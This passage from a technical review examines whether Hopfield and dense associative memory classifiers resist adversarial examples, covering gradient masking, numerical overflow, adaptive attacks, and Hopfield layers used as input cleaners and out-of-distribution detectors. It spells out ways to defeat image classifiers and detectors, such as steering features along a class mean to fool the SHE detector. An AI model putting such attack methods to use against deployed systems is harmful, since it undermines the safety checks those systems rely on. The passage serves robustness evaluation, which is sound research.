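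How easily a network gets there depends strongly on n. The slope parameter is β = 1/Tⁿ, and Krotov and Hopfield used a T of 500 to 700 for large n and a final T of 30 to 100 for small n. The contribution of one memory to the argument of the tanh for its own digit is then:

| Overlap with the memory | n = 2, T = 50 | n = 30, T = 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.81 | 0.0009 |
| 600 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| 700 | 1.13 | 12.6 |

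At n = 2, the argument of the tanh changes by less than half across this range. At n = 30, it goes from nearly zero to a value so large that the gradient rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The tanh then responds to changes in overlap only within a narrow band.

Below that band, the problem is the term F_{n−1}, which at n = 30 raises each overlap to the 29th power. For a normalised overlap of 0.02, the result is about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. When the overlap is negative, a rectified energy function and its slope are both exactly zero. If an image has a negative overlap with every memory, the gradient therefore gives the attacker no direction to follow, even in exact arithmetic.

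The error factor can add to the problem because, with m = 30, it raises the distance between a class score and its target to the 59th power. A score 0.5 away from its target gives a factor of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, while a score 2 away gives about 6 × 10¹⁷. At the start of an attack on a confident network, the largest errors are at the current winner, which the attacker wants to lower from +1, and the target class, which the attacker wants to raise from −1. These two units are also the most likely to be saturated.

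At high n, the gradient is a poor guide to distance even when it hasn't vanished. A common shortcut estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the gap between two scores by the length of the gap's gradient. In the example with overlaps of 0.6 and 0.5, the true distance is 2.8. Applied to the votes before the tanh, the shortcut gives 2.8 at n = 2 but only 0.56 at n = 30, although the boundary is the same. Applied after a saturated tanh, it gives an enormous distance or divides by zero.

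### Overflow at high n

High powers also produce numbers too large for 32-bit arithmetic. A perfect match on 784 pixels has an overlap of 784, and 784³⁰ is about 10⁸⁷. The largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3 × 10³⁸, so a perfect match overflows to infinity from n = 14 upward. With T = 600, the slope β is about 10⁻⁸³ at n = 30, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Multiplying zero by infinity is undefined, so a literal 32-bit version of the n = 30 classifier could not run.

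In an example from McAlister and colleagues with 10,000 neurons and n = 30, an overlap raised to the nth power can reach 10¹²⁰. They give the limit for 64-bit numbers as 10³⁸, but it is about 10³⁰⁸, so 64-bit numbers can still represent this value. To avoid overflow, they divide each overlap by the number of neurons and move β inside the energy function, so that the computer scales the numbers down before raising them to a power.

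They prove that dividing every overlap by 784 changes no decision. The energy function is homogeneous, meaning that Fₙ(cx) = cⁿFₙ(x) for any positive c, so the rescaling divides every vote by 784ⁿ and keeps their order. It also makes usable training settings easier to find. In the original version, the region of settings that worked for recalling random patterns moved as n grew and disappeared from their search grid at high n. In the rescaled version, the region stayed large and in nearly the same place.

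After rescaling, a failed calculation gives zero instead of infinity. McAlister and colleagues consider this the milder failure because the computation can continue. That is true for training, but zero is more dangerous in a robustness test. A zero gradient leaves the image unchanged, so the tester records the image as correctly classified and the attack as failed, whereas an undefined number would visibly spoil the experiment.

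The equivalence also provides a simple check for rounding error in a gradient attack. The original and rescaled networks compute the same function, so they have the same decision boundary and the same adversarial images. If the attack succeeds much more often on one than on the other, the difference comes from rounding.

### The saturated networks of 2017

Researchers learned to look for such effects partly from early work on networks much like a DAM with a steep tanh. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) added a training penalty that pushed every unit toward the flat part of its response, an idea inspired by the branches of nerve cells, which often behave like switches. They tested the networks on MNIST with a one-step attack that changed each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

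Their saturated convolutional network kept 98.45% accuracy under this attack. An ordinary network with the same design dropped to 5.62%, and one trained on adversarial examples reached 83.83%. The saturated network was also hard to fool with attacks that take repeated steps. For some changes of digit, such as turning a 3 into a 7, it resisted even after 30 million steps.

Nayebi and Ganguli also tracked how a network's output changed along a straight line from an image of one digit to an image of another. In ordinary networks the output changed gradually, while in saturated networks it stayed flat for long stretches and then switched abruptly. They thought the flat stretches probably made the saturated networks robust, since an attacker who follows gradients would have difficulty crossing them.

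But one of the lines in the same experiment ran from a 3 to a 7, and the output switched on the way. Images that the network classified as a 7 were therefore within reach of an attack with no size limit, yet the 30 million steps did not reach any of them.

A few weeks later, Brendel and Bethge (2017) trained similar networks and examined their gradients in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*. In the saturated network with sigmoid units, more than 98% of the gradient's entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so the attack left those images unchanged.

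Brendel and Bethge made the sigmoids less steep, calculated the gradient on this modified network, and used the resulting image against the original. Accuracy under attack fell from 96.6% to 1.7%. In a network with ReLU units and a saturated final softmax, scaling down the last layer reduced accuracy under attack from 98.0% to 8.4%. Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, so they could not be sure that the same attack would break Nayebi and Ganguli's own networks. But they had shown that a network can have nearly perfect accuracy under a gradient attack and still have almost no robustness.

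A saturated tanh is even easier to work around in a DAM classifier. The network applies the same tanh to all ten class totals, and because tanh is an increasing function, it never affects which total is largest. An attacker can leave it out and differentiate the totals directly, without any approximation.

An attacker can correct for the power n just as simply. When the class weights are ±1, the difference between two class totals is the votes for one class minus the votes for the other, and the attacker can take the logarithm of each set of votes. In the example with overlaps of 0.6 and 0.5, the shortcut for estimating distance then gives about 2.75 at every n, close to the true 2.8. An attacker who knows the architecture can therefore undo most of the flattening, and only the regions where every relevant memory has a negative overlap stay flat.

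### Warning signs and adaptive attacks

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise unusable. They broke six of these completely and one partially. One of their categories, shattered gradients, includes gradients that are wrong or non-existent because of numerical instability, as happens when a tanh saturates or a power underflows.

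They also listed five warning signs: a one-step attack does better than one with many steps; an attack without gradients does better than a white-box attack; an attack with no limit on the size of the change fails on some images; random sampling near an image finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses; and allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.

Athalye and colleagues warned that these signs may not catch every case, but many researchers began to treat a clean result as proof. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied defences that add random noise and concluded that the checklist isn't a conclusive test. The absence of these signs is only weak evidence that a defence is robust, although any sign that does appear is good evidence of masking.

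Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that even researchers who designed attacks against their own defences usually didn't test them thoroughly enough. They reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences they studied, mostly with simpler attacks than the original evaluations had used. A recurring fault in those evaluations was a loss function that did not track the attack's success, so even maximising it perfectly could miss an adversarial image. They also recommend trying gradient-free attacks when the loss is hard to differentiate.

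One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, resembles a high-n DAM in that a few units decide the output. It keeps the k largest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero. It was designed to break gradients, and a tiny change in the input can alter the set of winners and make the prediction jump. The DAM is a milder case because its votes change smoothly. As long as one prototype dominates, the gradient points along that prototype. The gradient changes direction quickly only near inputs where two memories have almost equal overlaps.

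AutoAttack deals with part of the problem automatically. Croce and Hein demonstrated the danger of scale on a CIFAR-10 model whose cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel. Ordinary PGD was ineffective against it, but dividing the model's scores by a constant, which changes no decision, gave a much more accurate picture. They therefore added a loss that doesn't depend on scale. It takes the gap between the correct class and its strongest rival and divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

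$$L=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

The z are the class scores, y is the correct class, and the numbers in brackets give the rank. For a correctly classified image, L lies between −1 and 0 and reaches 0 at the boundary.

If the attacker applied this loss before the tanh, it would cancel the effect of β in a DAM but not the effect of n. With one memory per class and overlaps of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, L is −0.55 at n = 2 and −0.996 at n = 30, although the image is equally far from the boundary. At n = 30, if the rival's overlap is less than about 57% of the winner's, the rival's effect on L is smaller than the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. The two PGD attacks in AutoAttack could then overestimate the robustness of a DAM, and the evaluation would depend on the other two attacks.

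An automatic test can badly overestimate robustness, as Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) show in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*. They placed a small image-cleaning network in front of a standard classifier and trained it briefly. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, one such model kept 88% accuracy under PGD and 75% under AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks, but only 1% under the gradient-free Square Attack. The model had no steps that break gradients and no rounding problems, so gradient masking can also arise in a smooth network with ordinary components.

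They then trained the classifiers on adversarial examples and picked one of three such models at random for every prediction, which disrupted Square Attack as well. The combination had 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 18.2% when the attacker built the images using the classifiers without the cleaning networks. A DAM classifier uses no randomness at test time, so Square Attack should remain informative there. Still, the gradient attacks that failed against the single model included FAB, which searches for the smallest successful change and had a reputation for coping with masking.

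*Adversarial Attacks and Their Effect on Neural Networks in Classification Tasks* (Bečková, 2024) comes closest to testing the effect of steepness itself. Bečková trained networks whose sigmoid units ranged from very gentle to very steep, and measured saturation and robustness after every pass through the training data. On all four image datasets, the steep networks were more saturated and harder to fool with a one-step gradient attack.

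She then tried an attack that changes one to three pixels. It uses the gradient to choose the pixels but finds their new values by trial and error. On the two colour datasets, steepness no longer made a clear difference. On MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, the steepest networks remained the most robust, although the attack still depended partly on the gradient.

Bečková concluded that the steep networks only seemed robust. To her surprise, their gradients were not generally smaller than those of the gentle networks, so the gradients had not vanished, even though they had become useless for attacks. Finding no zero gradients in a high-n DAM would therefore not rule out gradient masking.

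### The 2017 evidence in this light

Krotov and Hopfield published their experiments before the list of warning signs existed. Their results for n = 30 cover only part of it:

| Warning sign | Evidence at n = 30 |
|---|---|
| One step works better than many | They tried no one-step attack |
| An attack without white-box access works better | Transferred images did much worse, but the changes were not matched in size |
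| An attack with no size limit fails on some images | Not present: the error rate reached 98.8% |
| Random sampling finds what the gradient misses | They did no random sampling |
| Larger changes don't raise the success rate | They reported no sizes |

When the attack was unlimited, the descent from a clean image crossed the decision boundary in nearly every case. A descent that stalled before the boundary would have left the image correctly classified, so at most 1.2% of the descents can have stalled there. This rules out complete masking of the kind that Brendel and Bethge found, where the gradient was exactly zero for almost every image. It doesn't rule out partial masking, because Krotov and Hopfield used a fixed step length, which could have carried the descent through regions where an ordinary gradient attack would stall.

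The failed transfer is weaker evidence about the margin than it seems, because it tests only one direction per image, while the margin depends on the nearest boundary point in any direction. If the boundary is locally flat, a change in a random direction in 784 dimensions typically has to be about 28 times as large as one in the most efficient direction to reach it. A network could therefore withstand every adversarial image built on another network and still have a boundary very close to the data. Changes that transfer well between ordinary networks are far from random, but that may be because those networks have similar weights, which the n = 30 network does not share.

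The fitted softmax slopes, 26 at n = 30 and 4 to 4.7 for the other networks, can be used to estimate saturation indirectly. If the gap between the winning class's score and the others were the same for every image, these slopes would imply a gap of about 1.4 at n = 2 and n = 3, 1.6 at n = 20 and 0.24 at n = 30, out of a maximum of 2. The scores at n = 30 would then be around ±0.12, where the tanh still has almost its full slope.

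But the gap varies between images, and very different distributions can give the same average confidence. A slope of 26 would fit equally well if 95.5% of the images had fully saturated scores and the remaining 4.5% had a gap of only 0.1. So the slope alone doesn't show that most clean images have unsaturated outputs at n = 30. A histogram of the tanh arguments on clean images would show whether they do.

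Given the slopes, saturation is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. If the gaps are equal, the n = 20 network is the most saturated of the four, but the n = 30 network resists transferred images better. Saturation also does not explain the flat response to rubbish images, because their scores at high n are close to zero, where the tanh is not saturated.

### A test that would decide

The most direct evidence would be the smallest change that fools each network, measured on the same test images for every n. A fair comparison would need several networks at each n, all with the same m and similar accuracy. To preserve as much of the gradient as possible, the attacks should use 64-bit arithmetic and rescaled overlaps, leave out the tanh, and compare the logarithms of the votes.

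Gradient attacks that minimise the size of the change, such as FAB or the method of Carlini and Wagner, would give one estimate of each image's margin, and attacks without gradients would give another. Square Attack needs only the scores, while decision-based attacks need only the predicted label and so work even if the scores are completely flat. A decision-based attack can start from a real image of another digit, which is already across the boundary, and move back toward the original. For each image, the smallest change found by any attack is the best estimate of the margin.

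If the smallest input change that alters the classification grows with n under both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks, the decision boundary has moved away from the data. If it grows only under gradient-based attacks, while gradient-free attacks find equally small changes at n = 2 and n = 30, the apparent robustness is due to gradient masking. If the result is mixed, the difference between the two estimates would show how much of the gain is real.

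Any attack can miss a closer adversarial image, so even the best attack result is only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest one. For the nearest-prototype rule that a DAM approaches at very high n, the method of Voráček and Hein can use the memories to calculate this distance exactly. Applying it to prototypes learned at n = 30 would show how much margin they can provide under that rule, without relying on an attacker's gradient.

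## Hopfield layers that clean or screen inputs, 2020 to 2026

Since 2020, researchers have mostly used Hopfield networks as parts of larger models. Some place one before a classifier to repair damaged images. Others use the network's energy to reject inputs that resemble nothing in the training data.

Most of the evidence that Hopfield layers can clean or screen inputs comes from random corruption and unfamiliar data, not from adversarial examples. Random corruption, such as fog or blur, doesn't depend on the model. Unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) data belong to none of the classes that the model learned. An adversarial change is chosen to make a particular model fail, so a layer can do well on the other two kinds of input and still be easy to attack.

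### The continuous network and attention

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, designed a Hopfield network that can serve as a layer in a deep network. Such a layer needs continuous states and an update with a usable derivative. With x for the state, ξ^μ for the K memories and M for the length of the longest memory, the energy is:

$$E(x)=-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{\mu=1}^{K}\exp(\beta\,\xi^{\mu}\cdot x)+\frac{1}{2}x\cdot x+\frac{1}{\beta}\log K+\frac{1}{2}M^2$$

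The first term falls as the state lines up with a memory. The second stops the state from growing without limit, which could not happen with neurons fixed at +1 or −1. The last two are constants that keep the energy from going below zero. The update that lowers this energy is:

$$x'=\sum_{\mu=1}^{K}p_\mu\,\xi^{\mu},\qquad p_\mu=\frac{\exp(\beta\,\xi^{\mu}\cdot x)}{\sum_{\nu}\exp(\beta\,\xi^{\nu}\cdot x)}$$

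The new state is an average of the memories, weighted by a softmax over the overlaps. β controls the steepness of the softmax, much as n controls the steepness of the power in the earlier networks. Because the softmax uses an exponential, how strongly one memory dominates another depends on the difference between their overlaps, rather than on the ratio as it does with a power. With n = 30, an overlap of 0.6 counts 237 times as much as an overlap of 0.5, and β would have to be about 55 to produce the same advantage.

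Ramsauer and colleagues describe three kinds of resting state. If no memory stands apart from the others, the network settles near the average of them all. If a few memories resemble each other and differ from the rest, it settles near the average of that group. It returns a single memory only when that memory is well separated from the others, usually after one update.

The update is also the attention operation in transformers. The state is the query, the memories are the keys, and β is 1/√d_k, where d_k is the number of dimensions in a key. Another learned matrix turns the retrieved keys into values. Ramsauer and colleagues found that attention heads in a transformer's first layers mostly average over all the memories, and that heads in higher layers average over subsets. Attention in a working transformer is therefore often far from retrieving a single memory. In self-attention, the memories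 also come from the same input as the query, so an attacker who alters the input changes both.

The 2020 paper repeats the claim that the energy function of modern Hopfield networks makes them robust to adversarial attacks, citing Krotov and Hopfield's 2018 article, but that article includes no tests of an exponential energy or an attention layer. The exponential energy can't be enough by itself, because transformers also use attention and not all of them resist attacks.

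### What the layer does to a small change

The Jacobian, the matrix of the layer's derivatives, gives the effect of a small input change on the output. Let s_μ = ξ^μ·x be the overlap with memory μ. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial p_\mu}{\partial s_\nu}=\beta\,p_\mu(\delta_{\mu\nu}-p_\nu)$$

where δ_μν is 1 if μ and ν are the same memory and 0 otherwise. Now let Ξ be the matrix with the memories as columns. The overlaps are Ξᵀx and the output is Ξp, so the chain rule gives

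$$J=\frac{\partial x'}{\partial x}=\beta\,\Xi\,\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\big)\,\Xi^{\top}$$

The Jacobian is β times the covariance of the memories, where memory μ has probability p_μ. If one memory has nearly all the probability, the covariance is close to zero, and so is the Jacobian.

With only two memories, the formula becomes

$$J=\beta\,p(1-p)\,(\xi^1-\xi^2)(\xi^1-\xi^2)^{\top}$$

If their scores differ by 20 after multiplication by β, p(1 − p) is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so a small change to the input barely changes the output.

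That could mean that the input is safe, but the flatness doesn't show how far away the border is. Suppose the two memories are equally long and lie 10 units apart, and the input is 1 unit from the plane where both have the same weight:

| β | Score gap after multiplying by β | Largest factor by which J stretches a change | Distance to the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 |
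| 20 | 200 | 3 × 10⁻⁸⁴ | 1 |

Raising β a hundredfold makes the gradient too flat to use but does not move the decision boundary. Raising n had the same effect in the classifier with one memory per class.

When an altered input stays inside a memory's basin, the layer replaces it with something very close to that memory, so the classifier receives almost no trace of the change. The layer therefore does more than mask gradients. At the border between basins, however, it amplifies small changes. With β = 20 in the example above, the stretching factor there is 500, and moving the input by 0.1 across the border changes the output by almost the full 10 units. If an attacker pushes an input across the border, the classifier receives a nearly exact copy of the wrong memory.

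Ramsauer and colleagues prove a bound on how much of a change survives one update. It depends on the separation Δ, which is a memory's dot product with itself minus its largest dot product with any other memory. The surviving fraction is at most

$$2\beta K(K-1)M^2\exp\big(-\beta(\Delta-2rM)\big)$$

where r is the distance from the input to the memory, assuming that the resting state lies at least as close to the memory as the input does. Take ten memories of length 1 whose nearest neighbours have a dot product of 0.5. For an input 0.1 away from its memory, the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at β = 100. At β = 10 it is about 90, which guarantees nothing. The exponential can help only when r is below 0.25, while the border between two such memories lies 0.5 from each. A larger β makes the removal more thorough inside the basin, but only better-separated memories make the basin wider.

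An attacker who knows the memories doesn't need the layer's gradient. They can instead increase the state's overlap with the target memory minus its overlap with the current one. The gradient of this difference is constant, ξ^target − ξ^current, at every β. For an input in the layer's own space, that direction leads straight to the border between the two memories. If a deep network computes the state from pixels, the attacker can use the same difference as the objective and calculate its gradient through that network.

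### A memory layer in front of a digit classifier

Sargolzaei and Rueda (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Data Handling and Corruption Resistance via Modern Hopfield Networks*, tried using a Hopfield layer to clean inputs before classification. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to clean MNIST digits and trained the layer to return the originals. The layer has eight parallel heads, each comparing patterns in eight dimensions, with β set to 0.25 and up to five updates. Its output goes to a standard small convolutional network that they trained separately on clean digits.

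At test time the classifier labels each image twice, once as it arrives and once after cleaning. The system keeps whichever answer has the higher confidence. Sargolzaei and Rueda tested it on MNIST-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the 10,000 MNIST test images:

| Images | Accuracy of the classifier alone | Accuracy with the memory layer |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 14.35% | 97.00% |
| Glass blur | 39.66% | 89.79% |
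| Motion blur | 47.40% | 90.82% |
| Impulse noise | 77.49% | 95.90% |
| Brightness | 82.66% | 96.98% |
| Translation | 47.42% | 44.36% |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 75.92% | 89.76% |
| Clean | 99.04% | 98.87% |

The average rises by 13.84 percentage points. The gain comes entirely from the first five rows, and the other ten corruptions show a small net loss. Fog is the most striking case because the layer was trained only with Gaussian noise. When a digit is shifted sideways, the layer often redraws it well, but the classifier still gets it wrong.

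Sargolzaei and Rueda also replaced the Hopfield layer with a convolutional autoencoder trained on the same noise, and accuracy barely improved. That autoencoder compresses each image into 72 numbers and often destroyed the digit. The comparison therefore shows that the Hopfield layer did better than one fairly weak cleaner, but not how a stronger denoising network would do.

They ran no adversarial attack on the classifier or through the memory layer. They present the method as something engineers could combine with a defence against attackers, not as a defence in itself.

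The rule for choosing between the two answers would be a serious weakness in that role. Suppose an attacker alters a 3 so that the classifier labels the raw image an 8 with 99.99% confidence. Even if the layer removes the change perfectly and the classifier then labels the result a 3 with 99% confidence, the system answers 8. The attacker can ignore the memory layer and concentrate on making the classifier very confident in the wrong answer. In the corruption tests, the system used the raw image every time for digits with a stripe across them.

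A stricter design would drop the raw image and classify only the cleaned one. Any attack would then have to work through the Hopfield layer, and a failed PGD attack would be weak evidence of robustness, as Boytsov and colleagues found with their image-cleaning network. A fair test would include an attack that doesn't use gradients. It could also use the method of Athalye and colleagues, who ran the cleaning step normally but calculated the gradient as if that step returned its input unchanged. This works well for cleaning steps because a good one hardly alters a clean image.

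### Hopfield energy as a detector

The detector proposed in 2017 uses a high-n network that discards any input it classifies with low confidence. Zhang et al. (2023) use the energy for a similar purpose. They pass the training images through an ordinary classifier and store the features, which are the outputs of its second-to-last layer. For a new image, the classifier picks a class, and the detector compares the image's features with the stored features of that class. A high energy marks the image as unfamiliar.

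Their simplified version, SHE, stores only the average pattern m_c for each class c and uses the dot product m_c·x as its score. Hofmann, Schmid and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-based Hopfield Boosting for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that this is what remains of the full Hopfield score when β goes to zero:

$$\lim_{\beta\to0}\frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\frac{1}{K_c}\sum_{\mu=1}^{K_c}\exp(\beta\,\xi^{\mu}\cdot x)\Big)=\frac{1}{K_c}\sum_{\mu=1}^{K_c}\xi^{\mu}\cdot x=m_c\cdot x$$

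Here K_c is the number of stored patterns for class c. SHE thus belongs to the Hopfield family but has no steepness at all.

A simplified Hopfield score detects unfamiliar images about as well as the full Hopfield energy. *Rectified Lagrangian for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Modern Hopfield Networks* (Moriai, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on networks trained on CIFAR-10, with nine other image collections as unfamiliar data. The usual measure, FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar images that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar images pass. With a ResNet-18 network, 7.41% passed on average under either Hopfield score, against 34.19% under the classifier's softmax confidence. On two other networks, the Hopfield scores differed by at most 0.3 percentage points. The detectors' success with unfamiliar photographs therefore doesn't seem to come from a steep energy.

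The results also depend heavily on the network that supplies the features. Hofmann and colleagues trained their own ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and averaged 31.66% for SHE and 30.77% for the full energy over six collections. They suspect that Zhang et al.'s stronger image augmentation in training explains the gap.

Their own method, Hopfield Boosting, goes further and trains the network on examples of what to reject. It keeps one memory of familiar images, X, and a second memory of auxiliary outliers, O, with 50,000 patterns in each. The score is the difference between the two log-sum-exp terms:

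$$s(x)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{\xi\in X}\exp(\beta\,\xi\cdot x)-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{\xi\in O}\exp(\beta\,\xi\cdot x)$$

During training, the method picks outliers near the border between the two memories more often, because distant ones teach the network little. The average share of unfamiliar images that passed, compared with the best earlier method in their tests, was:

| Familiar data | Best earlier method | Hopfield Boosting |
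|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.28% | 0.92% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.24% | 7.94% |
| ImageNet-1K | 50.74% | 36.60% |

Most of the improvement over SHE comes from training with outliers. When Hofmann and colleagues removed the outlier loss from training, the CIFAR-10 figure rose from 0.92% to 50.40%. When they trained with a standard outlier method and used the full Hopfield energy only as the score, the figure was 2.72%.

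The steepness β is modest for the smaller datasets. All vectors are scaled to length 1, and β is 4 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so a memory with an overlap of 0.9 counts only 1.5 times as much as one with an overlap of 0.8. For ImageNet-1K, β is 32 and the first memory counts about 25 times as much, which is closer to the 34 times that n = 30 would give.

The detector misses some unfamiliar images even without an attacker. Hofmann and colleagues looked for datasets that would expose its weaknesses, and found that the CIFAR-10 model accepted as familiar 40.81% of the images in Four Shapes, a set of simple geometric figures. A competing method accepted 62.55%. They suspect that this is a general weakness of training with outliers, because the network learns to reject inputs that resemble the outliers it has seen.

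Moriai and colleagues point to a different problem, which arises when the same network both cleans and screens inputs. An ordinary modern Hopfield network has no memories for unfamiliar inputs, so it moves every input toward the memories of familiar data. In their experiment, unfamiliar images started with clearly higher energies than familiar ones, but after four updates the two groups were almost impossible to tell apart. A system should therefore measure the energy before it cleans the input.

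Their remedy adds a resting state at zero. If the sum of the exponentials falls below a constant γ, the update sends the state to zero instead of to a memory. At zero, each of the K exponentials equals 1, so any γ above K makes zero a stable resting state. With memories trained for the purpose, the share of unfamiliar images that passed fell from 7.41% to 5.85% on the ResNet-18. The main benchmark measured the starting state without running the updates, so these figures support the trained score more than the new resting state.

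### Inputs built to fool a detector

All of these detector results concern ordinary images from other collections. None of them come from images optimised to get a low Hopfield energy.

*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) distinguishes attacks that make an unfamiliar image pass as familiar from attacks that get a legitimate image rejected. A self-driving car that slows down when its camera feed looks abnormal is vulnerable to the first kind, because an attacker could hide the abnormality.

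SHE's score is easy to attack. It is a dot product, so its gradient with respect to the features is m_c, which is constant for a given class. An attacker only has to find pixel changes that push the features along m_c, and the convolutional network that computes the features has no special protection against this. SHE doesn't scale the features to a fixed length, so making them larger in that direction raises the score, and the scoring formula sets no upper limit. Hopfield Boosting does fix the length, which prevents attackers from raising the score this way, but its score still depends on features from a network whose output may change a lot in response to a small change in the pixels.

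An adversarial example aimed only at the classifier may also get past such a detector. An attack that makes a network see a cat as a dog can move the image's features into the region where dog images lie, so the detector finds a good match among its stored dog features. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 detectors that work on top of an already trained network against attacks of this kind, and credited only two with even partial robustness. SHE isn't among the 16, but KNN, which they don't rate as robust, is probably the closest of them to the Hopfield scores because it also compares an image's features with stored training features.

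Lyons Keenan and colleagues come closest to a direct test in an appendix, where they combine SHE with their own adversarially trained network. That network learns from attacked images, both familiar and unfamiliar, so any robustness of the combination could come from the training. A test of what the Hopfield energy contributes would have to use an ordinary network, make the energy the attacker's objective, and compare the result with an attack on a plain confidence score that changes the images by the same amount.

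### Hopfield layers inside transformers

*Outlier-Efficient Hopfield Layers for Large Transformer-Based Models* (Hu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tests a modified attention layer, based on Hopfield networks, in language and vision transformers. The "outliers" are uninformative tokens, such as punctuation marks, that attract a lot of attention and produce extreme values inside the model, rather than unfamiliar or hostile inputs. The new layer reduced the largest values in the models' outputs by more than 26% on average, which makes it easier to store the models at lower precision.

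*On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) adds a hidden state, taken from the Hopfield equations, that carries attention scores from one layer to the next. It reports higher accuracy in vision and language models and less rank collapse, in which a deep transformer's tokens become too similar to each other. Neither result measures adversarial robustness.

There seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 that runs PGD or AutoAttack against Hopfield or associative-memory layers in a transformer. Such a test would need to compare the modified transformer with a matched one that uses ordinary attention. Ordinary attention already performs the Hopfield update, so only a difference between the two could be evidence that the modification helps.

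## Settling dynamics and prototype-like weights without a steep energy, 2021 to 2025

The n = 30 networks of 2017 combined a steep energy, memories that look like digits and a design derived from an energy function. Any of these could have made them harder to fool. Later researchers built networks with only some of these properties. They attacked two kinds, and both resisted small changes better than ordinary networks did, though neither used a power anywhere near 30.

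### Networks that settle on an answer

Equilibrium propagation (EP) is a method for training networks that settle into a low-energy state, as a Hopfield network does. Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024), in *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained with Equilibrium Propagation?*, attacked image classifiers of this kind. Their network has four convolutional layers, with connections running both up and down between neighbouring layers, and a final layer that reads out the class. With s⁰ for the image, s^ℓ for the state of layer ℓ and w for the weights, and leaving out pooling, the energy is:

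$$E=\frac12\sum_{\ell\ge1}\lVert s^{\ell}\rVert^2-\Phi,\qquad \Phi=\sum_{\ell\ge0}s^{\ell+1}\cdot\big(w_{\ell+1}\,s^{\ell}\big)$$

No term in the energy multiplies more than two states together, so it is no steeper than the 1982 Hopfield energy. The network holds the image fixed and updates its layers until they stop changing.

Training runs the network twice more from that resting state, once with a small pull toward the correct answer and once with a small push away from it. Each weight changes according to how the product of the two states it connects differs between these runs. The rule is local because updating a weight requires no information from distant layers.

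Mansingh and colleagues trained five copies of each model. They compared the EP network with an ordinary convolutional network (CNN) of similar size, a small vision transformer and CNNs trained on adversarial examples. PGD took 20 steps, and Square Attack ran on 600 images per dataset. Some of the accuracies were:

| Test | EP network | Ordinary CNN | Transformer | Adversarially trained CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
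| CIFAR-10, clean | 88% | 88% | 85% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, L2 size 0.31 | 63% | 31% | 48% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, L2 size 1.00 | 15% | 11% | 19% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10, Square Attack, 8/255 | 47% | 13% | 15% | 50% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 64% | 67% | 59% | 62% |
| CIFAR-100, AutoAttack, 1/255 | 51% | 38% | 35% | 60% |
| CIFAR-100, AutoAttack, 8/255 | 6% | 7% | 7% | 17% |

The last column is for a CNN trained on L2 changes of up to 0.5. The EP network clearly outperforms the ordinary CNN for small changes, but this advantage almost disappears under PGD at a size of 1.00 and is gone under AutoAttack at 8/255. Square Attack gives the best evidence of a real gain, because it uses no gradients and the 34-point gap is far larger than the sampling error for 600 images.

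According to the abstract, the EP network's robustness is comparable to that of adversarially trained networks. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over all attacks and strengths, is 58%, compared with 60% and 61% for two adversarially trained CNNs. But that average gives tiny changes to the images as much weight as large ones.

The table above leaves out the AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 because the published figures for the EP network look like a copying error. They are 86%, 63%, 44% and 15%, the same as its PGD figures, although the two attacks used different norms and perturbation sizes. No other model has matching figures for the two attacks.

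The results of the Carlini-Wagner attack are also hard to interpret. This attack minimises the squared size of the change to the image plus c times a penalty for failing to fool the network. With c = 1 on CIFAR-100, the EP network kept 29% accuracy and the adversarially trained CNNs only 4% to 5%, although those CNNs did better under strong PGD, AutoAttack and Square Attack. At a fixed c, a network with small gaps between its class scores can seem more robust than it is, because closing a small gap reduces the penalty very little. On CIFAR-10, the transformer beat the EP network at every value of c.

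### Whether settling hides the gradient

Mansingh and colleagues suggest that the network gets rid of small changes as it settles. That is a good description of the Hopfield layers that clean images, where the image is only the starting state. In an EP network, however, the image stays in place throughout, as the pixels do in a DAM classifier. An altered image changes the energy function itself, and the resting state s* moves with it. Differentiating the condition for rest, s* = ∂Φ/∂s, gives

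$$\frac{ds^*}{dx}=\big(I-\Phi_{ss}\big)^{-1}\Phi_{sx}$$

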